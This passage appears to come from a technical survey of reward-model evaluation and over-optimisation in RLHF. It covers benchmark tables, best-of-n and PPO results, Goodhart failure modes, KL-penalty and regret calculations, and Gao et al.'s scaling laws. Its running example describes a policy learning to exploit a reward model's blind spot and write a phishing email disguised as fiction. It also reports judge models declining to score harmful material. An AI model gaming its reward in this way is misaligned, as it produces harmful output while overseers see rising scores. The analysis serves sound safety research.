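The table shows the percentage of correct safety judgements for some of the stronger models of each kind. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM are open generative reward models, and LMUnit is a generative judge that scores answers against written criteria.

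| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench 2, safety | RMB, harmlessness best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 96.7 | 82.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Discriminative | 94.0 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Discriminative | 84.4 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Discriminative | 96.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | – | 68.2 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative | – | 68.2 |
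| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative | – | 58.0 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 91.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 89.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 88.1 | – |

The RMB figures are the ones Skywork published in 2025 to present its own models, though the GPT-4o figure matches the one from Zhou and colleagues. On RewardBench 2, the best discriminative models lead by about 5 points, but a good refusal detector could account for that. On RMB, the 8B V2 model leads GPT-4o by almost 15 points, while the older 27B Skywork model trails it by 8. The training data seem to matter more here than whether a model writes text. (The 0.6B model's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-4o is too small to mean much on 1,677 lists.)

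The 82.8% also looks a little too high. When people judged a sample of RMB's harmlessness pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's labels 78.0% of the time. The V2 model agrees with those labels more often, even though it has to score the preferred response above several rejected ones at once. At this level, the score probably measures in part how well a model reproduces GPT-4's judgements, and GPT models were among those that labelled V2's training data. However, on a separate set of pairs where all three annotators agreed, GPT-4's harmlessness labels matched theirs 97.6% of the time, so the disagreements are mostly about contested cases.

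Generative models also sometimes decline to judge on these tests. Zhou and colleagues found that some gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on RMB's helpfulness tests but got only 51.8% on harmlessness best-of-n, and why Gemini 1.5 Pro got 29.9%. Malik and colleagues warn that companies' safety filters may have blocked some of their requests. The scores may therefore understate how well these models judge when they answer.

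A reward model that serves as the sole training signal has to judge helpfulness as well as harm. Zhou and colleagues conclude that few models are good at both, because the rankings on the two goals had a correlation of −0.57 among the ten best models overall. This is weak evidence, partly because ten models is a small sample. Choosing models by their combined score also creates a negative correlation, even between unrelated abilities, because a model weak on one goal makes the list only if it is strong on the other. In the V2 family, both abilities improve from the 0.6B Qwen3 model to the 8B Llama model, with helpfulness rising from 68.4% to 82.3% and harmlessness from 69.1% to 82.8%.

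All the generative models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the discriminative models may have lost their lead. However, newer averages on RewardBench 2 are not always comparable with those on the original leaderboard. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests generative judges on only five of the six subsets and sets aside 100 items from each for developing the judges' instructions.

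### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used a Tulu model to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, then measured the quality of the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger ones produced too many correct answers for the selection to matter much. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not safety.

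Zhou and colleagues tested safety by having reward models choose among five answers to prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Models with better RMB scores tended to make better choices, and RMB's best-of-n scores generally predicted the quality of these choices better than its pairwise scores did. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so the experiment can't show whether those reward models would also choose needless refusals.

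A high correlation across many models also doesn't help much in choosing between two good ones. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.97, but those models ranged from excellent to deliberately broken. Among strong models, Liu and colleagues found that an increase on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably come with better scores on newer benchmarks. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found a negative correlation between the top models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained with them.

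Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with their 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before PPO. The table shows five of the runs.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
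| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models came from Tulu models, had seen the Tulu preference data and scored between about 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Accuracy did matter below that range, where the worst reward model scored 6.1 and its policy scored 38.0. In this experiment, the benchmark therefore helped rule out bad reward models but not rank the decent ones. The team reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so these figures would not show any damage later in training.

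The most surprising result is in the last row, where the reward model with the highest accuracy and the best best-of-n result barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy starting from different models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu respectively. Meta and the Tulu team both built on the same Llama base model, but their later training differed. Repeating these runs with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt performance, as in the row with only Skywork data.

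They advise copying the training recipe of a good reward model and applying it to a model related to one's own policy, instead of downloading the highest-scoring model. This would rule out using an off-the-shelf Skywork model for most policies. However, Skywork's own training runs don't fit the pattern. Both of its Llama-based 8B models improved the Qwen policy, and the older one slightly harmed the Llama policy. A mismatch in ancestry is a risk, but it doesn't always prevent learning. Neither set of experiments includes separate results for the safety of the trained policies.

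### When the right answer leads by too little

Benchmark accuracy also does not measure the size of most score gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers to one prompt. Even if a reward model ranks these answers perfectly, training can still be slow if the scores are nearly equal.

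The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each possible answer and turns these numbers into probabilities. Each training step changes the number for answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - V(x)\big], \qquad V(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y'\mid x)\, r(x,y')$$

where $V(x)$ is the policy's current average score on the prompt. If every answer scores close to the average, the bracket is close to zero for all of them and the policy hardly moves.

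For the policy that refuses the phishing request 30% of the time and otherwise writes the email, the next table compares three reward models that all score the refusal higher. The last column uses the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$.

| Refusal's lead over the email | Benchmark result | Reward variance | Relative speed at the start | Refusal rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
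| 2 | Correct | 0.84 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.2 | Correct | 0.0084 | 1/10 | 34% |
| 0.02 | Correct | 0.000084 | 1/100 | 30% |

All three have perfect accuracy on this pair, but with the smallest gap the policy at first learns a hundred times more slowly. With the same KL penalty, its refusal rate also never gets much beyond its original level.

If a reward model's score gaps between good and bad responses are all small, a developer can multiply the scores by a constant. Uneven gaps are harder to fix. Suppose a reward model scores good recipes 5 points above bad ones, but scores refusing to write a phishing email only 0.1 points above writing it. A benchmark counts both judgements as correct, but PPO would change how the language model writes recipes much more than how it responds to phishing requests. GRPO largely avoids this problem because it rescales rewards within each group of responses to the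 same prompt.

One subset of RewardBench 2, Ties, tests score gaps using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score correct answers above wrong ones by more than the correct answers' scores differ from each other. The 8B Qwen3 version of Skywork V2 has a higher average over all six subsets than the older 27B model, but it scores lower on Ties (72.9 against 81.8). Ties has no safety prompts. A safety version could compare several acceptable refusals with several harmful answers, to test whether the score gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the acceptable refusals.

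Reward variance also depends on the policy that generates the answers. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and almost identical scores to another's. This may be part of why Skywork's older 8B model helped the Qwen policy and not the Llama one, though nobody has published the score spreads needed to test this explanation. A developer can measure the spread before training by sampling several answers per safety prompt from the policy and comparing their scores.

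## Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A reward model that gets most comparisons right still scores some answers too high and others too low. Over a policy's ordinary answers, such errors can largely cancel out in the average. They stop cancelling once training or best-of-n favours high scores, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by being overrated. We can write the score as

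$$r(x,y) = g(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

where $g$ is the gold reward and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. Optimisation depends only on the sum, so it tends to increase both parts.

### Selection with ordinary errors

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one as its gold reward plus an error. The gold rewards and errors follow independent normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring answer scores about 2.5 points above average. About 1.25 points of that gain are gold reward, and the other half is error.

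For independent normal errors, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid r] - \mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

If the errors have three times the variance of the gold rewards, only a quarter of the gain in score is a gain in gold reward. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

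With errors of this kind, a higher score always comes with a higher expected gold reward. The gold reward rises by less than the score, but more selection never makes the answers worse. But Gao and colleagues measured gold rewards that rose and then fell, so real reward models must also make errors of another kind.

Best-of-n also moves the output distribution away from the starting model. The usual formula for this distance is

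$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the answers that best-of-n returns. For $n = 16$ the right-hand side is about 1.8 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Many papers treated the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its $n$ samples, as with long open-ended answers. With few possible answers it can be far too high. For the policy that either refuses the phishing request (30%) or writes the email (70%), best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats, and no larger $n$ can raise it above $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.2$.

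The formula depends on $n$ but not on the reward model, so best-of-16 moves about equally far from the starting model whether the reward model is excellent or terrible. The KL divergence alone therefore doesn't show whether the answers improved.

### What happens with a blind spot

Now suppose a user asks for the phishing email as part of a scene in a novel. Each answer from the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a chapter that contains a complete, working email, and the reward model wrongly scores these chapters above all other answers. Best-of-$n$ returns such a chapter whenever the $n$ samples include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

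In the next table, the errors are still independent and normally distributed for every answer except the harmful chapter. In the last column, the harmful chapter's gold reward is 5 standard deviations below the average of the other answers.

| $n$ | KL divergence, at most | Gold gain without the blind spot | Chance of returning the harmful chapter | Gold gain with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
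| 4 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 63% | −2.32 |

As $n$ increases from 16 to 1,000, the gain from ordinary selection rises by about one standard deviation, while the harmful chapter becomes 40 times as likely. The average gold reward rises and then falls, even though the reward model doesn't change and its score keeps rising.

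Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart and expect it to explain most of the fall they measured. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that length is good in general. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any that annotators compared. This can happen even if nobody attacks the reward model and the policy has no internal representation of it.

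*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a more extreme case of the same pattern. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably tends towards catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount leads to good outcomes, much as a moderate $n$ does here.

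A limit on the KL divergence gives less protection than the table suggests. Best-of-16 returns the harmful chapter 1.6% of the time, with a KL divergence of up to 1.8 nats. But a policy that wrote the chapter 36% of the time, and left the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged, would also have a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. Reinforcement learning can in principle concentrate its changes on one type of answer, whereas best-of-n spreads them over all answers.

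Training with a KL penalty leads to a similar problem. Suppose the chapter scores 10 points more than every other answer, and the others all score about the same. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the chapter by $e^{10/\beta}$. The table compares this with the plain phishing request from earlier, where the refusal correctly scores 2 points more than the email.

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Refusals of the plain request | Harmful chapters for the disguised request |
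|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 96% |
| 2 | 54% | 13% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.7% |

A coefficient of 5 nearly suppresses the harmful chapter, holding it to 0.7%, which is still seven times the starting rate. It also suppresses most of the useful learning, as refusals of the plain request rise only from 30% to 39%. At a coefficient of 1, the policy learns to refuse the plain request fairly often but almost always writes the harmful chapter for the disguised one. The probability of the harmful chapter passes 50% when the excess score divided by $\beta$ exceeds $\log 999 \approx 6.9$. With an excess of 10 points, this happens at coefficients below about 1.45. An excess that large is plausible, given the 22.9-point gap from Skywork's older 8B model on an arithmetic problem.

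### Light and heavy tails

The damage that the largest errors can do depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, from heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if, as $t$ grows, the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential function $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$.

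Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The construction raises the probability of a few extremely overrated answers and barely changes the rest. Suppose the chance of an error exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$ in one distribution and $e^{-t}$ in another. For each threshold $t$, a new policy raises the total probability of answers with errors above $t$ to $10/t$.

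| Threshold $t$ | Answers above it in the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail ($1/t^3$) | KL divergence, light tail ($e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

At every threshold, the average error rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and 10 points with the light one. With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve this increase with almost no KL divergence by making the overrated answers rarer and more extreme. In the last row, 99.99% of its answers come from the same distribution as before, so the average gold reward hardly changes if gold rewards have a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, a huge score with no real improvement, "catastrophic Goodhart". With the light tail, the KL penalty discourages this strategy, because more extreme errors are so rare in the starting policy that favouring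 them adds too much KL divergence.

They also prove a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. If the gold reward has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as the KL coefficient approaches zero. This result is hard to apply to safety because the gold reward for a refusal does have an upper limit. The independence assumption is also doubtful. The harmful chapter's error has an upper limit and therefore a light tail, but the policy still learned to exploit it because the error fell on exactly the harmful answers.

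Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much independence matters. Gold rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For answers between −1 and 1, the error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and for all other answers there is no error. A score above 10 can come from a truly exceptional answer, but it is vastly more likely to come from a mediocre one with a large error. Even extreme selection therefore can't push the average gold reward beyond a fixed limit. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because among mediocre answers the best ones need the smallest error to reach a high score. The limit is finite in either case.)

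To see whether real reward models have heavy or light tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The result on random token sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think such models can still be over-optimised because their errors are not independent of quality.

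However, samples of this size can't rule out rare blind spots. If a type of answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000, there is an 85% chance that a sample of 16,000 answers contains none of that type.

### Low average error and high regret

Even a reward model with a very low average error can lead to high regret. Regret here means how much less gold reward a policy gets when it is trained on the reward model instead of the gold reward, with the same KL penalty.

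In the harmful chapter example, suppose every ordinary answer has a gold reward of 0 and a score of 0, while the chapter has a gold reward of −10 and a score of +10. The reward model's error on the chapter is 20 points, but its average absolute error over the starting policy's answers is only 0.02 points. About 2 in 1,000 random pairs of answers contain one chapter and one ordinary answer, so a random benchmark would rarely expose the mistake. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy has an average gold reward of about −9.6, compared with almost exactly 0 after training on the gold reward. With $\beta = 5$, the average is about −0.07.

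Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove an upper bound on this loss for rewards between $-B$ and $B$:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2B/\beta}}{\beta}\; \mathrm{sd}(g)\; \mathrm{rms}(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\mathrm{sd}(g)$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $\mathrm{rms}(\varepsilon)$ is the root-mean-square error, both over the starting policy's answers. If the error shrinks to zero at a fixed $\beta$, the regret does too, so a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees a good policy.

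The exponential factor can make the bound too large to be useful. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the root-mean-square error is 0.63. The bound on regret is 2.2 points for $\beta = 5$ but 97 million points for $\beta = 1$, although the gold rewards span only 10 points. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret unless it is extremely small or the KL penalty is strong.

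The training loss can be even less informative than the average error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 5 points to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting 5 from the score of every refusal doesn't change the gap within any pair, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

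For the phishing request, this shift would change the refusal's score from 2 to −3 and the email's from 0 to 5. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would refuse about 0.01% of the time instead of 76%, even though both reward models have the same training loss. The first Skywork models avoid this problem on their safety prompts because every training pair for those prompts contains a refusal and a compliant answer. A similar problem could still arise between two types of answer that are never paired in their data, such as a plain harmful answer and the same content inside a story.

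More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gold reward that any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. If gold rewards follow independent normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For an invented value of $p = 0.001$, the 80,000 pairs of the first Skywork dataset would support a gain of at most 3.2 standard deviations, and V2's 26 million pairs would support 4.7. The corresponding KL divergences are 5.1 and 10.9 nats. Beyond those points, further optimisation cannot raise the limit on the gold reward, but it can still exploit errors.

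This limit assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers other than the two compared. Real reward models generalise, so the exact numbers don't apply to them, but the slow growth might. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

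The kinds of comparison also matter. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, cited by Aouad and colleagues, showed that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. A pessimistic estimate assumes a low reward where the data leave the score uncertain. Their guarantee still requires that the comparisons cover the relevant answers.

### How proxy and gold gains separate

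Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give exact formulas for what happens at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Write $\pi_\beta$ for the optimal policy. Rearranging the exact solution gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. We can average this equation once over the optimal policy's answers and once over the starting policy's answers. Subtracting the second average from the first removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

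$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\beta)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the phishing example with $\beta = 1$, the refusal rate rises from 30% to 76%, which increases the average score by 0.92. The two KL divergences are 0.45 and 0.47, which also add up to 0.92. Earlier work had described the gain as roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

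This first formula only concerns the score that training optimises. A second formula also covers the gold reward. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which training changes the probability of answer $y$. Then the gain in any reward $r'$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r', w\big), \qquad w(y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}]}$$

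The gold reward increases if the answers that become more common are better than average, and decreases if they are worse. For the harmful chapter with a score of +10 and a gold reward of −10, $w$ is about 957 at $\beta = 1$, while every ordinary answer becomes 23 times less likely. The covariance with $w$ is +9.56 for the score and −9.56 for the gold reward. The score and the KL divergence would be the same if the chapter were excellent, so a developer could not detect the harm from them.

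The reward model's error enters $w$ through the factor $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Halving $\beta$ squares this factor, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues see as the reason aggressive training on a proxy causes so much trouble. But a large error isn't always harmful, because the damage depends on which answers the reward model overrates. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out, and one that overrates good answers can raise the gold reward.

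The covariance formula only requires answers from the starting policy, so a developer can estimate the gain in gold reward before any training by sampling answers and scoring them with both the reward model and a gold standard. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, about 1,000 samples per prompt were enough to estimate the optimal gain in score, though small values of $\beta$ needed more. But that many samples can miss a blind spot. A type of answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time, and the estimate would then show no sign of the problem.

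### Which results apply to real training

Some of these results assume rewards without an upper limit, and some assume that training reaches the exact optimum.

| Result | Does it need unbounded rewards? | How much optimisation does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n returns a blind spot | No | Any $n$, with higher risk as $n$ grows |
| Heavy tails allow a huge score without real improvement | Yes, for the score | Training has to find such a policy |
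| Light-tailed, independent errors allow unlimited improvement | Yes, for the gold reward | The exact optimum as $\beta$ approaches zero |
| Upper bound on regret | No, this version assumes bounded rewards | The exact optimum for a given $\beta$ |
| Jeffreys and covariance formulas | No | The exact optimum for a given $\beta$ |

A language model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues argue that the result still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to sufficiently large values. They also think training is more likely to increase the reward and the KL divergence together than to find one of the special policies with almost no KL divergence.

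Real training also falls well short of the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts, with a reward model learned from safety comparisons. Within a KL divergence of about 9 nats, the score could in theory rise by at most 2.76. Best-of-n raised it by 2.72, the best GRPO run by 2.12 and the best PPO run by 2.08. The exact solution therefore overstates how efficiently reinforcement learning raises the score. These figures measure the proxy and not the gold reward, so they don't show that reinforcement learning is safer at a given KL divergence.

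A rough calculation suggests how a blind spot might develop during training. In the simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, a refusal that has a 30% probability and scores 1.4 points above average gets an initial push of 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. A harmful chapter that has a 0.1% probability and scores 10 points above average gets a push of 0.01. Early training would therefore bring mostly real improvements, while the chapter slowly became more common and its push grew. A developer who checked only the early results would see the policy getting safer.

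GRPO limits the effect of very large scores. If seven of eight answers have the same score and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65, whether its lead is 10 points or 1,000. Making a rare error more extreme therefore doesn't increase its advantage, which removes much of the danger from heavy tails. But a harmful chapter still gets the largest possible advantage whenever the policy samples one. With 10,000 disguised requests and eight answers to each, about 80 groups would contain such a chapter even if the policy never changed. Each update that reinforces a harmful chapter also makes the policy more likely to produce another.

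## How over-optimisation grows with training

A blind spot can make the gold reward rise and then fall as optimisation continues, but a developer can't use the selection argument to predict when the fall will begin. To find that point, researchers have to check many thousands of answers, from many stages of training, against a better standard than the reward model. Paying people to do this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton reduced the cost by using a large reward model in place of the human annotators.

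### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and used the gold model to score the results. In most experiments the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

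The gold model produced every label, so any disagreement between the two scores counts as a proxy error. The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a proxy with 12 million parameters picked as the number of samples grew.

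| $n$ | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused paragraph about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Sampling found the right answer within the first 10 samples and lost it again within the next 20. The gold score fluctuates on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

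### The two curves

Gao and colleagues describe these curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. Both coefficients depend on the reward model, and each method has its own pair. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.)

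The team found these formulas by trying several candidates, so they summarise the data and don't follow from a theory. The team settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted well when they then ran best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is a fairly strict test. The team points out that the formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

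Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. This gives

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\quad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1},\quad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

(A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the score peaks.)

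The paper shows its fitted coefficients only as plots, so the next table uses invented ones: $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.24$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | $d$ | $n$ for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
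| 20 | 4.5 | 1.3 billion | −0.53 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10 | – | – | 0.47 |

Best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 here, while reinforcement learning peaks at about 20 and then declines more slowly. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n has lost its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning has lost its gain at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times.

Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so over-optimising more slowly per unit of KL doesn't make it the safer method. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked quite similar. Reinforcement learning started with a somewhat larger gap between the two rewards and later reached a higher peak gold reward. A KL limit that works well for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to where to stop a PPO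 run.

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The curve for reinforcement learning therefore also shows roughly how the gold reward changes over training. If the gold reward peaks after 1,000 steps, the formula predicts that it will fall back to its starting value after about 2,700, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

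The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also roughly separate the kinds of error described in the selection argument. The proxy reward grows almost linearly with $d$. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the loss from ordinary errors, and they attribute $\beta$ mostly to blind spots.

### What moves the peak

$\beta$ decreased roughly logarithmically as the number of reward model parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, the team could keep $\alpha$ the same for all sizes, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from the smaller $\beta$. In the invented example, cutting $\beta$ by 20% moves the best-of-n peak from a KL divergence of 4 to 6.25 and the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 70. It also raises the highest gold reward for reinforcement learning from 1.08 to 1.61. Because the peak is so sensitive to $\beta$, a small error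 in estimating $\beta$ leads to a large error in predicting when to stop.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. Going over the same data repeatedly made little difference. A validation loss of 0.693 corresponds to guessing, and 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Four passes over those comparisons gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

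Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but their evidence for this is weak. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports contrary evidence, though for accuracy rather than validation loss. Policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy had quite different regrets.

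Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is some evidence that larger policies don't automatically exploit a reward model more, but it comes from only two policies, both from the GPT-3 era. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

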